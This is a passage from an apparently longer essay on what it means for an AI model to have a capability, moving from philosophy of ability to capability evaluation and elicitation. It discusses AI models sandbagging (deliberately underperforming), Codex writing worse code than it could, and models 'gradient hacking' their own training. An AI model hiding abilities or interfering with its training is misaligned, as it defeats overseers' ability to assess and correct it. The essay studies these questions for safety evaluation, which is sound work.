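2. In every case so far, the chance that the person can do the task is at least as high as the chance that they will try and succeed. For Ginger, the figures are 10% and 2%.
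3. If trying and succeeding entails being able, this is exactly the pattern we should expect.

This is an argument to the best explanation rather than a proof. It gets some support from the fact that it sounds odd to say "Susie might try to hit the bullseye and succeed, but she can't hit it".

The same judgments count against the idea that ability requires control. We know that Susie has no real control over whether she hits the bullseye, so if ability required control, the chance that she can hit it would be zero rather than 0.1%. Fixed thresholds have the same problem, even for people who usually succeed. With a threshold of 90%, it would be certain that a player who makes 95% of her free throws can make the next one, when the natural answer is presumably 95%. Moving the threshold changes which cases it gets wrong, but the answer is still always zero or 100%.

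A conditional analysis does better. If "Susie can hit the bullseye" means "If Susie tries to hit the bullseye, she will", its probability should be the probability that she hits it given that she tries, which is 0.1%. This assumes that the probability of "If A, then B" is the probability of B given A. Most people would say that "If I toss this coin, it will land heads" has a 50% chance of being true, which fits that assumption. On some theories, the coin conditional is true only if tossing the coin guarantees heads, which would make its probability zero. Mandelkern rejects those theories, partly because they give this result.

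The two probabilities sometimes differ. In the lift with crossed wires, Susie has no chance of reaching the second floor if she tries to go there, but it is certain that she can reach it. Mandelkern therefore treats the match between the probabilities as a default, and favours the act conditional analysis because it explains both the default and the exceptions.

That analysis also has a problem. Suppose that Ann can draw one card from either of two packs and wants a club. If drawing from each pack counts as a separate action, the chance that at least one of these actions would give her a club is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16, or 7/16. Yet nobody seems to think the chance that Ann can draw a club is 7/16. Mandelkern replies that many people also say 1/4 when asked directly for the chance that there is a pack from which Ann will draw a club if she draws from it. If so, the puzzle may be about conditionals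 rather than ability.

For the model that solves its problem 2 times in 1,000, Mandelkern's view implies that there is about a 0.2% chance that it can solve the problem on its next attempt. Willer's view implies that it can't, because 0.2% isn't a good chance. The two views differ on whether the success rate is part of what "can" means or a measure of how confident we should be that the model can do it. Someone who accepts Mandelkern's view could still require safeguards whenever the probability is above some level.

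### Can control be defended?

In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan imagines a player who always hits the dartboard but often hits the bottom half when aiming for the top, and vice versa. Before the throw, it seems wrong for the player to say either "I can hit the top" or "I can hit the bottom". But the dart will land in one half, so if success entails ability, one of the two claims must be true. The result seems even stranger if we divide the board into a million tiny regions, because there must then be a particular region that this unreliable player can hit.

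Mandelkern can reply that one of the claims is true but nobody knows which, and that the player should assert neither because neither is probable enough. Boylan instead explains this by saying that neither claim is true or false yet. "S can do A" is true if some available action would settle that S does A, as when an expert has a throw that always hits the bullseye. It is false if every available action would settle that S doesn't, as when all of a player's throws miss the board. For a player in between, the claim is indeterminate. If that player then hits the bullseye, it becomes true that the player was able to.

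This account explains why we have to concede "I can hit the bullseye" after a hit, even though it is a strong claim before the throw. It also suggests an answer to the argument from chance. People who think the future is open still say that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads tomorrow. Similarly, there could be a 0.1% chance that "Susie can hit the bullseye" will turn out to have been true. The drawback is that control is no longer necessary in retrospect, since a lucky hit is enough to show that Susie was able to hit the bullseye on that throw.

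The philosopher Fusco builds control into the definition of ability. As Mandelkern summarises the view, S can do A if it is possible that S's own powers guarantee that S does A. Susie's powers never guarantee a bullseye, so on this view the chance that she can hit one is zero. A defender could say that the answer of 0.1% is a mistake, since people often reason badly about probability. But Mandelkern points out that people usually give up such mistakes once someone explains them, and no obvious explanation would persuade them to change 0.1% to zero. The view also implies that we should be able to say "There's no chance that Susie will be able to hit a bullseye, but she might hit one", which sounds contradictory. I think this is a serious problem for any view on which Susie is definitely unable to hit the bullseye.

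In *Ability as Dependence Modality*, Santorio argues that "S is able to do A" requires the result to depend on S's own features rather than on luck or outside help, so success doesn't entail ability. Santorio doesn't think the missing requirement is control, because people say that steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons and that a patient is able to fight off a virus, and neither involves control.

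A small causal model makes this more precise. Let each variable be 1 for yes and 0 for no. A throw is good (*T*) if the player intends to throw (*I*) and is either skilled (*K*) or lucky (*L*), so *T* = min(*I*, max(*K*, *L*)). The dart hits the target (*H*) if the throw is good and background conditions such as the wind are favourable (*B*), so *H* = min(*B*, *T*). Suppose *I* and *B* are both 1. Ava is skilled (*K* = 1), so she hits the target whatever the value of *L*, and is therefore able to hit it. Ben is unskilled (*K* = 0), so he hits the target only if he is lucky (*H* = *L*), and "Ben is able to hit the target" is therefore neither true nor false.

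In Santorio's best example, a magician called Camille will cast a spell on Ben's dart as soon as it leaves his hand, so it is bound to hit the target. Ben would succeed every time he tried, but it still seems wrong to say that he is able to hit the target. This is a problem for the conditional analysis and for Estlund's formula. Jaster can avoid it by counting situations without Camille as relevant, since Ben would usually miss in those. A model that always gets the right answer because a tool supplies it is in much the same position as Ben, so testers who want to know what the model itself can do would have to test it without the tool.

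It is less clear whether Santorio can explain the judgments about chance. When we know that a sentence takes something false for granted, asking for its probability usually seems confused. Mandelkern's example is asking how likely Liam is to miss another rent payment when he has never missed one. If "Susie is able to hit the bullseye" takes for granted that the result doesn't depend on luck, asking for its probability should seem just as confused, but it doesn't.

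Santorio observes in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* that if Ava has a ticket in a fair lottery, it sounds wrong to say either that she is able to win or that she is unable to. We should expect this if both claims are neither true nor false. Mandelkern could reply that people are also reluctant to say outright that a ticket will lose, although almost every ticket does.

### One success and general ability

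The disagreement about whether success entails ability concerns specific abilities, such as hitting the bullseye on a particular throw at 3 pm. No one in this debate thinks that one success shows a general ability. Mandelkern says that doing something once "obviously doesn't show that you can do it in general", and accepts that general ability very plausibly involves control. Boylan and Santorio also limit their arguments to specific abilities. Jaster holds that one successful case is rarely enough.

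Claims about what AI models can do are usually general. A company that says its model can write working software means that customers can expect it to do so in future, and a single successful attempt doesn't show that. Boylan and Santorio both mention a way to define general ability in terms of specific ability, on which S has the general ability to do A if S is generally able to do A on particular occasions. On Mandelkern's view, the model with 2 successes was able to solve the problem on those two attempts. If it was unable to on the other 998, it isn't generally able to solve the problem in one attempt. So even if success entails specific ability, a claim about general ability still requires something like the tendency in the thick reading.

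The phrase "was able to" makes it easy to confuse the two kinds of claim. Boylan and Schultheis note in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis* that "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" usually implies that he lifted it. Similarly, "The model was able to solve the problem" may only mean that it tried and succeeded once, whereas "The model is able to solve problems like this" suggests that it would usually succeed.

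## Harding and Sharadin's account: success when the model is directed at the task

Philosophers developed the conditional analysis for people, and it isn't obvious what would count as trying for a language model. Harding and Sharadin (2024) suggest an answer in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and it counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. Harding and Sharadin call this the conditional analysis of model abilities, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* reports it. The account doesn't require a model to be an agent or have intentions, and they say it doesn't depend on whether this is really trying.

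The account is about general abilities, such as adding two-digit numbers, not whether a model will get the next sum right.

### Three demands on a definition

Harding and Sharadin's main example is Kevin, who may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he identifies one forgery, he may just have guessed. A definition of capability should therefore require reliability across a range of cases. For a model, the cases are queries, which are particular instances of the task, such as pairs of numbers to add.

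A definition should also separate competence from performance. Kevin doesn't lose his ability when he is distracted or the lighting is poor. Millière and Rathkopf give a similar example of a model that can process a text for a variable number of internal steps before answering. In one test, someone putting glow sticks in jars needs larger jars because something is too big, and the model has to say what. After a few steps it favours "jars", but after more steps it favours the correct answer, "glow sticks". The weights are the same both times, so the wrong answer doesn't show that the model was unable to solve the problem.

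Finally, a definition should not count coincidental success as ability. Suppose Kevin identifies every vase correctly because he has seen them all before and memorised the labels. Or suppose he sorts the vases by how worn they are, and the forgeries happen to be the most worn. He is reliable in both cases, but neither shows that he can detect forgeries.

Language models do both of these things. Harding and Sharadin cite McCoy and colleagues' study of BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Three rules of thumb explained most of its success, and one of them was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. That rule would accept "The postman bit the dog" as following from "The dog bit the postman". When the researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT did worse. Kıcıman and colleagues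 found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects, so its answers on that dataset were poor evidence that it could reason about causes. Kearns (2026) complains more broadly that researchers often report benchmark scores as if they were capabilities, even though test questions may have leaked into the training data.

Requiring a minimum success rate doesn't solve this problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* uses one to exclude "lucky guesses", but a model that has memorised an answer may give it every time.

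How much memorisation matters depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin allow that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. Millière and Rathkopf hold that a model with a giant lookup table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle new ones, but that a model with a general method would be, even if no human adds that way. These verdicts are compatible. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could memorise all their sums. On Harding and Sharadin's view, it would then arguably be able to add two-digit numbers, though not to add in general.

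### The definition

Harding and Sharadin oppose the view that a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across queries. They think most people who build and test models assume something like this. The view adds a reliability requirement to the existential analysis. It meets the first two demands, because one lucky answer isn't enough and failure with a bad prompt doesn't count against the model. But a model that has memorised the test still counts as able to do the task.

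On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model can do A if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, across queries, its output reliably succeeds at A whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model is directed at doing A. Here "the model" means only the architecture and weights, so even the software that splits text into tokens is a background condition.

The new condition changes which outputs count. A correct output no longer counts in the model's favour if something other than the task explains it, and an incorrect one no longer counts against the model if it wasn't an attempt. On this view, safety training mostly makes attempts at harmful tasks rarer and has little effect on how often those attempts succeed. (A model trained never to attempt a task is a harder case.)

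### Testing for an attempt with 23 + 34

To find out what an output is directed at, Harding and Sharadin propose changing the input and running the model again. An output is directed at a task if it meets two conditions:

- The output changes when the input changes in a way that is relevant to the task.
- The output stays the same when the input changes in a way that is irrelevant to the task.

Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" Changing 23 to 24 is a relevant change, and rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" is an irrelevant one. A model that is adding correctly will answer 58 to the first new question and 57 to the second. A model whose answers are always one too high would answer 58 to the original question, then 59 and 58 to the new ones, so it would still count as trying to add and failing.

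Suppose the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model answers 57, which is correct, without doing any addition. If the tester changes 23 to 24, the answer is still 57, so the output fails the first condition. Suppose instead that the tester tells the model to answer any question with a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to produce 57, again without adding. If the tester then replaces the + sign with "plus", the model will probably produce a different number, and the output will fail the second condition.

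One change of each kind isn't always enough, because the model can pass by luck. If it picks each of the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60 equally often, it has a 10 in 11 chance of giving a new number when 23 becomes 24, and a 1 in 11 chance of repeating 57 when the wording changes. It would therefore meet both conditions about 8% of the time. With three different rewordings, that falls to about 0.07%.

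Testers also have to choose the changes carefully. A model that multiplied the numbers would answer 782 to the original question, 782 to the reworded one and 816 when 23 became 24. It would pass both conditions as a test of whether it was adding. Harding and Sharadin's answer is to look for changes on which the rival explanations make different predictions. For example, the tester could ask for 22 + 35. The sum is still 57, but the product falls to 770. (This also means that a "relevant" change has to be one that changes the correct answer, or a perfect adder would fail the test.)

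The second condition is too strict for tasks with many acceptable answers. A model that writes a program twice will rarely write the same text, even with the same prompt, so testers would have to compare what the programs do.

### The evaluation protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure with five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and write many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each set.
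3. Run the model on every query.
4. Check whether each output is directed at the task, using a test chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that are not.
5. If there is a set of background conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, conclude that it has the ability. If there is no such set, conclude that it lacks the ability.

Suppose testers give a model 100 queries. It declines or does something else in 60 cases and makes a real attempt in the other 40, of which 36 succeed. The protocol uses the success rate among real attempts, which is 90%, rather than the 36% rate across all queries.

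The 40% attempt rate is a propensity. Multiplying it by the 90% success rate of attempts gives an overall success rate of 36%. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted performance better when they included propensities as well as capabilities, as we would expect if success depends on both.

Harding and Sharadin think that different prompting methods affect different parts of this calculation. Few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples before the question, works partly by making the model more likely to attempt the intended task. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to reason step by step, which makes an attempt more likely to succeed. The table continues the invented example.

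| Prompt | Attempts per 100 queries | Successes | Success rate, all queries | Success rate, attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 40 | 36 | 36% | 90% |
| With solved examples | 80 | 72 | 72% | 90% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 40 | 38 | 38% | 95% |

The solved examples seem to have doubled the model's ability if we measure success across all queries, but on Harding and Sharadin's account they only doubled the number of times the model attempted the task.

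### What the discarded outputs could hide

Discarding 60 outputs leaves less evidence. If the 40 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 36 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 76% to 97%. If the model had made only 4 attempts and all had succeeded, the range would be about 40% to 100%.

The attempts may also be unrepresentative. If the model attempted the easiest 40 queries and would have failed the other 60, it can do only 36% of all 100. If it would have succeeded on all 60, it can do 96%. We can't tell from the results alone where in that range the answer lies.

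Mistakes in step 4 matter too. If testers wrongly discarded ten failed attempts, the success rate should have been 36 out of 50, or 72%. This mistake is tempting because a very bad answer can look like no attempt at all. Choosing the test in advance reduces the temptation.

In ordinary logic, "if the model tries, it succeeds" is true whenever the model doesn't try, so a model that recites a recipe whatever the question would count as able to do anything. To avoid this, the definition needs to require a minimum number of attempts. Harding and Sharadin don't set one, but they say that the evidence for an ability is stronger when the model attempts more queries, and that we should be wary of claiming an ability when it attempts only a narrow range. In such cases, they suggest judging success partly by what happens inside the model.

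A model may also use only part of its ability on a task, so dividing outputs into attempts and non-attempts is too simple. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks in a simulated environment. The models could measure each block repeatedly, but each measurement was typically off by 10% of the block's height. They often took too few measurements, even though they could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task.

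Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as (*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (*R*<sub>c</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>). *R* is the model's average result, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the average result of acting at random, and *R*<sub>c</sub> is the average result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. They estimate *R*<sub>c</sub> by testing the model on each step separately. In an invented example, if a model's towers averaged 16 cm, where acting at random would average 15 cm and full use of its abilities would average 17 cm, its goal-directedness would be 0.5. Most of the eight models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks, and urging them in the prompt to do well helped only somewhat.

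This is a problem for Harding and Sharadin's protocol. A model that measures each block only once still responds to the blocks' heights and can ignore irrelevant changes in wording, so its output would probably count as an attempt. The protocol would then count its failures against it and understate its ability. Everitt and colleagues avoid this only by assuming that a model that can do every step can also do the whole task, but combining the steps might be a separate ability that the model lacks.

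### Can behaviour show what an output is directed at?

People can disagree about whether a change to the input is relevant. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about letter puzzles, in which a model sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another string in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. That conclusion holds only if the scrambling was irrelevant to the task and should have made no difference. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles add a second task, counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without tools.

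The result can also depend on which irrelevant changes the testers try. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square in 300 grids with varying numbers of walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to how well the model moved, which suggests that its moves were directed at the goal. But when the researchers added a useless key in another version, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

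Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour never fully settles what an output is directed at. Their test also can't distinguish two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, such as understanding a language and perfectly imitating someone who does. They say testers may need to look inside the model. Arghal and colleagues did this by training small programs to extract information from the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map.

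Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers who look inside a network can find information that contributes little to what the network does. An output may also have no single best explanation. They describe a network that had learned a general method for a kind of addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. Answers it had memorised earlier in training still interfered with the method, so its outputs came from both calculation and memory.

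Another option is to define capability without asking what the output is directed at. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol" and avoids inferring intent. This makes results easier to check, but whoever writes the protocol still has to decide which prompts to allow. If the protocol includes the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57", a model can get 23 + 34 right every time, and the obvious reason to exclude that prompt is that the model isn't adding.

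### Which background conditions count

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires success in only "some" set of background conditions, and testers can always try another prompt or tool. They can show that a model has an ability by finding one set that works, but they can't show that it lacks the ability without ruling out every set they haven't tried. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly says that it is particularly hard to be sure a system lacks a capability, because what the system does depends on how skilfully the user instructs it.

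Trying many prompts can also make a model seem more able than it is. Suppose a model guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions and has a 50% chance of getting each one right, whatever the prompt. It will get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. If testers try 100 prompts and the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one prompt will reach that score. To guard against this, they can test the best prompt again on new questions.

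Some prompts give the model part of the solution. Harding and Sharadin say their definition excludes a prompt that contains the answer, because a model that copies the answer isn't attempting the task. But their definition doesn't exclude a prompt that explains step by step how to multiply. A model that follows the explanation will change its answer when the numbers change and keep it when only the wording changes, so it will pass the test. Harding and Sharadin therefore seem committed to saying that this model can multiply. That may be right, since a person who needs the instructions to assemble a wardrobe can still assemble one.

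Harding and Sharadin treat tools differently. If part of the surrounding setup stays the same in every evaluation, they think it makes sense to count it as part of the model. If the surrounding software becomes complex enough, they count the whole system as a new model, which may have abilities the original lacks. They regard these boundaries as largely a matter of convention. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurement methods and scales people choose.

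A company can narrow the choice of background conditions by considering only those in which its product will be used. Customers who use a model through a website can usually change the prompt but not the sampling method. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output. The model behind it keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the ability in that deployment. A model can also have an ability only in a particular deployment, for example because it has memorised every question it will receive there. This approach is less useful for a model whose weights are public, because users can change almost all the background conditions. They can also fine-tune the model, which on Harding and Sharadin's account creates a new model, though the ease of fine-tuning is indirect evidence about the original model's abilities.

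*The Master Key Hypothesis* averages performance over prompts instead of searching for the best one. It counts a capability as present if average performance across queries and prompts is significantly above a baseline and remains so after small changes in wording. But if a model succeeds 90% of the time with one prompt and never with nine others, its average is 9%, which is a fair estimate for someone who picks one of the ten prompts at random but far too low for someone who has found the prompt that works.

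Harding and Sharadin would use the 90%, provided the outputs are real attempts, and they would also compare models by each one's score with its best prompt. Suppose one model scores 80% with prompt A and 70% with prompt B, while another scores 60% with A and 85% with B. The first model would seem better if testers used prompt A for both, but the second is ahead by 85% to 80% when each is given its best prompt.

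## Defining capability by what elicitation can bring out

Under a common working definition among AI researchers, a model is capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by prompting it or giving it a little more training. The definition leaves aside what the model's output is directed at, so testers don't have to decide which failures were real attempts. If they can get the model to succeed, they conclude that it was capable of the task all along. But training can also give a model a new ability, so success after training doesn't show that the model was already capable.

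### The Codex definition

OpenAI's Codex was an early model for writing code. An appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives two conditions, either of which is enough for a model to be capable of a task. (The same paper has a method of estimating pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.)

- People can make the model do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on much less data than the original training used, by "model surgery", or by some other technique that draws on latent capabilities instead of adding new ones.
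- The model is capable of a second task that it could not do without doing the first. For example, a model that can correct the grammar of a French text must be able to find the mistakes.

OpenAI's researchers needed this definition to define misalignment. A model that writes faulty code because it can't do better is weak. If it could do better and could tell that the user wanted better code, they counted it as misaligned with the user's intentions.

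Researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. In one condition the examples were correct, and in the other each contained a subtle bug. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was larger for larger versions of the model. Telling Codex to write correct code despite the earlier bugs helped only a little. Since the weights were the same in both conditions, the researchers concluded that Codex could write better code than it did after the buggy examples.

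They also considered another explanation, that the buggy examples were so unlike the training data that Codex really couldn't write good code after seeing them. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the public code they had trained Codex on contained plenty of similar mistakes. Even if they were wrong, Codex could still write good code relative to its weights alone, and would lack the ability only relative to its weights and a buggy prompt together.

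The Codex definition resembles the thin reading in requiring only one technique that works. But the model has to do the task when that technique is used, and most testers would want it to do so regularly. Prompting can't help UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks every token at random, because it ignores its prompt, and a small amount of training would not teach it to program. The definition therefore avoids the thin reading's worst result, which is to count UNIFORM as capable.

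The Codex definition is closer in structure to Mandelkern's act conditional analysis, on which S can do A if some available action would lead to S doing A. That analysis doesn't specify which actions are available, just as the Codex definition doesn't specify which techniques draw on latent capabilities. The definition can't settle this by itself, because it uses the word "capabilities" to explain what being capable means.

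### The blue banana

*When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) defines a capabilities evaluation as a test of whether a model could do a task "if it were trying to", which is the conditional analysis again. This definition differs from the Codex definition because a model might be able to do a task if it tried, even if none of the techniques testers use get it to do so.

Carlsmith (2023), in *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*, discusses the hypothesis that, with rare exceptions, if a model can do a task and people can check whether it has done it, then they can get the model to do it with existing training techniques. The hypothesis excludes wildly superhuman models. "Sandbagging" here includes failures that aren't deliberate, since a model may fail because it lacks information about its own abilities.

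Carlsmith's example is a computer that you don't know how to hack. A blue banana will appear on its screen only if someone hacks it. A model is able to hack the computer but is strongly disposed not to. If the hypothesis is true, you can probably train the model to make the banana appear.

The main argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the knowledge and the banana provides a clear signal of success, so training can gradually adjust the weights towards whatever produces the banana. The main argument against it is that training has no good attempt to reinforce if the model produces only failed hacks and you don't know what a successful one looks like. Carlsmith was unsure whether the hypothesis was true, and also stated a weaker version for tasks that people can already do themselves. People can write demonstrations of those tasks and train the model to imitate them, so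 they don't have to wait for it to succeed.

One reader objected in the comments that the hypothesis was false, tautological or too imprecise to assess, depending on what "capable" meant. Researchers often take "capable" to mean that a little fine-tuning would get the model to do the task. The hypothesis then means that if you can train a model to do something, you can train it to do it. On the thin reading, the hypothesis is clearly false, because UNIFORM can hack the computer but no ordinary training would make it do so.

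The reader listed several cases that a precise version of the hypothesis would have to handle. The table gives five of them, for a model that cost $100 million to train. The last column gives the verdicts from the discussion that followed.

| An attempt that fails | A later attempt that succeeds | Does this refute the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone spends a certain time on prompts | Someone else spends the same time and finds a better prompt | No |
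| Fine-tuning for $1,000 gives 50% success | Fine-tuning for $1 million on more data gives 95% | No |
| Fine-tuning for $1,000 gives 50% success | Fine-tuning for $1,000 on better data gives 95% | Only if the first attempt had been far more expensive |
| Testers use the techniques of 2023 | Testers use the techniques of 2033, with similar data and computing power | It depends on the details |
| Testers use existing techniques | A domain expert studies the failures and writes guidelines for the prompt | No |

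The verdicts rely on a proposal by a second commenter, who defined the two halves of the hypothesis separately. A model is *capable* of a task if it would start doing the task after fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations, say at most 1,000. The demonstrations can be hypothetical, in which case we imagine that people who know how to do the task wrote them without tailoring them to this model. *You can get* the model to do the task if you could make it do so with a large budget for research and computing, say 1% of the cost of its training.

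With these definitions, the hypothesis is no longer a tautology. You don't have 1,000 demonstrations of how to hack the computer, because you don't know how. The hypothesis is that if such demonstrations would have been enough, you can get the same result without them by spending up to $1 million. It would be false for this model if $1 million of work produced no banana and a hacker then produced one with a few hundred examples.

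The proposal also explains why the 2033 case is unclear. If both attempts had small budgets, the first might have failed because people in 2023 knew less about training. If both used 1% of the original budget, the second might have taught the model something new.

The second commenter pointed out a practical problem with the 1% figure. Checking 1,000 abilities at $1 million each would cost $1 billion, ten times the cost of the original training. The commenter hoped that developers could instead train a model not to sandbag on about ten randomly chosen abilities, and that the effect would carry over to the rest. That depends on sandbagging having a common cause, but a model could fail one task because of a bad prompt and another because of its safety training.

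Another problem is that the definition relies on people who know how to do the task. A model might be able to prove a theorem that nobody has proved, but no one could write the demonstrations needed to fine-tune it. For such tasks we can still ask what the model would do if it tried, but we can't use the fine-tuning test to find out.

The second commenter gave a different definition for models that might be able to "gradient hack" (interfere with their own training so that it doesn't change them as intended). Such a model is capable of a task if it would do the task whenever that helped it achieve its goals. This is much closer to Hubinger's definition than to the Codex one. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues that current models would have difficulty interfering with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on demonstrations, so the first definition may be enough for them.

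### Revealing an ability or adding one

Suppose a model gets 50% of a set of yes-or-no chemistry questions right, as it would by guessing. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it gets 95% of new questions right. The scores would be the same whether the training taught the model chemistry or taught it to give answers based on chemistry it already knew.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose distinguishing the cases by how much useful information the model absorbs during training. Before the model trains on each example, they record the surprise of the correct answer, which is −log<sub>2</sub>*p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gives that answer. An answer with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 1 bit. They add up the surprise over all *n* examples and subtract *n* times the finished model's average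 surprise on new questions. The result is the excess description length.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's average surprise on new questions is 0.3 bits after training on 1,000 examples. If the model already contained the chemistry knowledge before training, its surprise might stay at 1 bit for the first 10 examples and then drop to 0.3 bits for the other 990, for a total of 307 bits. Subtracting 300 bits (0.3 for each example) leaves 7. If it had to learn the chemistry, its surprise might fall evenly from 1 bit to 0.3 bits over the 1,000 examples, for a total of about 650 bits, which leaves 350. Two models with the same scores before and after training can therefore differ by a factor of 50 in the bits left over.

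The measure excludes memorisation that doesn't help with new questions. If the answers in the training data are random, a model may memorise them, but each new answer still has a surprise of 1 bit, so the excess is close to zero.

Other studies also suggest that a model needs less training when it already has some of the knowledge. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), for example, reports on fine-tuning a model to match medical terms to their identifiers in a standard catalogue. The model learned pairs faster when it already had some latent knowledge of them, and its learning of those pairs had levelled off by the tenth pass through the data. It was still learning other pairs up to the twentieth pass.

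*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) closed up to half of the performance gap the researchers targeted. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That is far too little to hold a chemistry course, so most of what the model needed must already have been in the other parameters.

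However, a small amount of information can also add an ability. Rosa couldn't open her safe in one try because she didn't know its four-digit code. The code contains only about 13 bits, and a single training example could supply it to a model. The model could then state the code, but it would be wrong to say it could have done so all along. Yet it would count as having had that ability under both the Codex requirement of "much less data" than the original training and the limit of 1,000 demonstrations, unless we add a further condition.

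#### Did the tester supply the answer?

A natural condition is that the tester must not supply what the model lacks. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) build this into their definition in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it does so with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. For translating single French words into English, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary isn't.

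These two prompts are easy to classify, but the expert's guidelines in the table of cases are harder. Suppose a model keeps failing at a laboratory calculation. If the expert writes "check your units", the model still has to know how to check them and how to do the rest of the calculation. If the expert writes out the conversion that the model gets wrong, the prompt supplies part of the answer. Most useful guidelines probably fall somewhere between these two.

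Testers can make progress by using the same method on a model known to lack the ability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the general point that a procedure provides no evidence of a capability if it is equally likely to produce a success without that capability. Suppose the guidelines raise the score of the model under test from 20% to 90%. If they do the same for a much weaker model, they probably contain most of the solution. If the weaker model stays at 20%, the model under test must be contributing something that the weaker one lacks. That might only be the ability to follow complicated instructions, so testers would need to choose the weaker model carefully.

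#### Could the model already reach the answer?

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, compare what a model can produce before and after training. Their test is what the model can produce in practice with limited sampling, search and training, which they call its "accessible support". Like Harding and Sharadin, they reject bare possibility as a test. In their view, training elicits a capability when it makes accessible behaviour more frequent, and creates one when it makes new behaviour accessible.

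They describe three kinds of behaviour. The first is behaviour the model produces reliably. The second is rare but appears if people sample many times. The third depends on something, such as a long series of unlikely steps, that ordinary sampling can't be relied on to produce. The model's success on its programming problem, which it solved 2 times in 1,000, is an example of the second kind.

Li and Liu use a formula to show why training can affect rare behaviour so much. In one common form of reinforcement learning, developers reward good answers but penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If *p* is the original probability of an answer, *R* is its reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off gives each answer a new probability proportional to *p* × exp(*R*/*β*). The table shows the resulting success rates for three models when a working program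 earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

| Original success rate | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.2 | *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 23% | 98% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 1 in 10<sup>470</sup> (UNIFORM) | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Halving the penalty from 0.2 to 0.1 takes the first model from usually failing to almost always succeeding. The training has only changed how often the model produces programs it already produced occasionally, although the result looks like a new ability. The same training does nothing useful for UNIFORM, whose success rate would still be about 1 in 10<sup>466</sup>.

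The formula also understates the difficulty for the second model. It describes the best possible result, but training can reward successful attempts only once the model has produced some. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts will need about a million attempts, on average, to produce its first success.

What is accessible therefore depends on the budget. A developer that makes ten million attempts will see about ten successes and can train on them, while a user who makes a thousand will almost certainly see none. The same training could then count as eliciting an ability under the developer's budget and creating one under the user's. Li and Liu accept that accessible support is relative in this way, and that there is no single way to measure it. Its dependence on the budget seems tolerable if people state the budget along with the claim. For risk assessments, the budget should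 presumably be one that a likely attacker could match. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* makes a similar comparison between testers and the people they stand in for.

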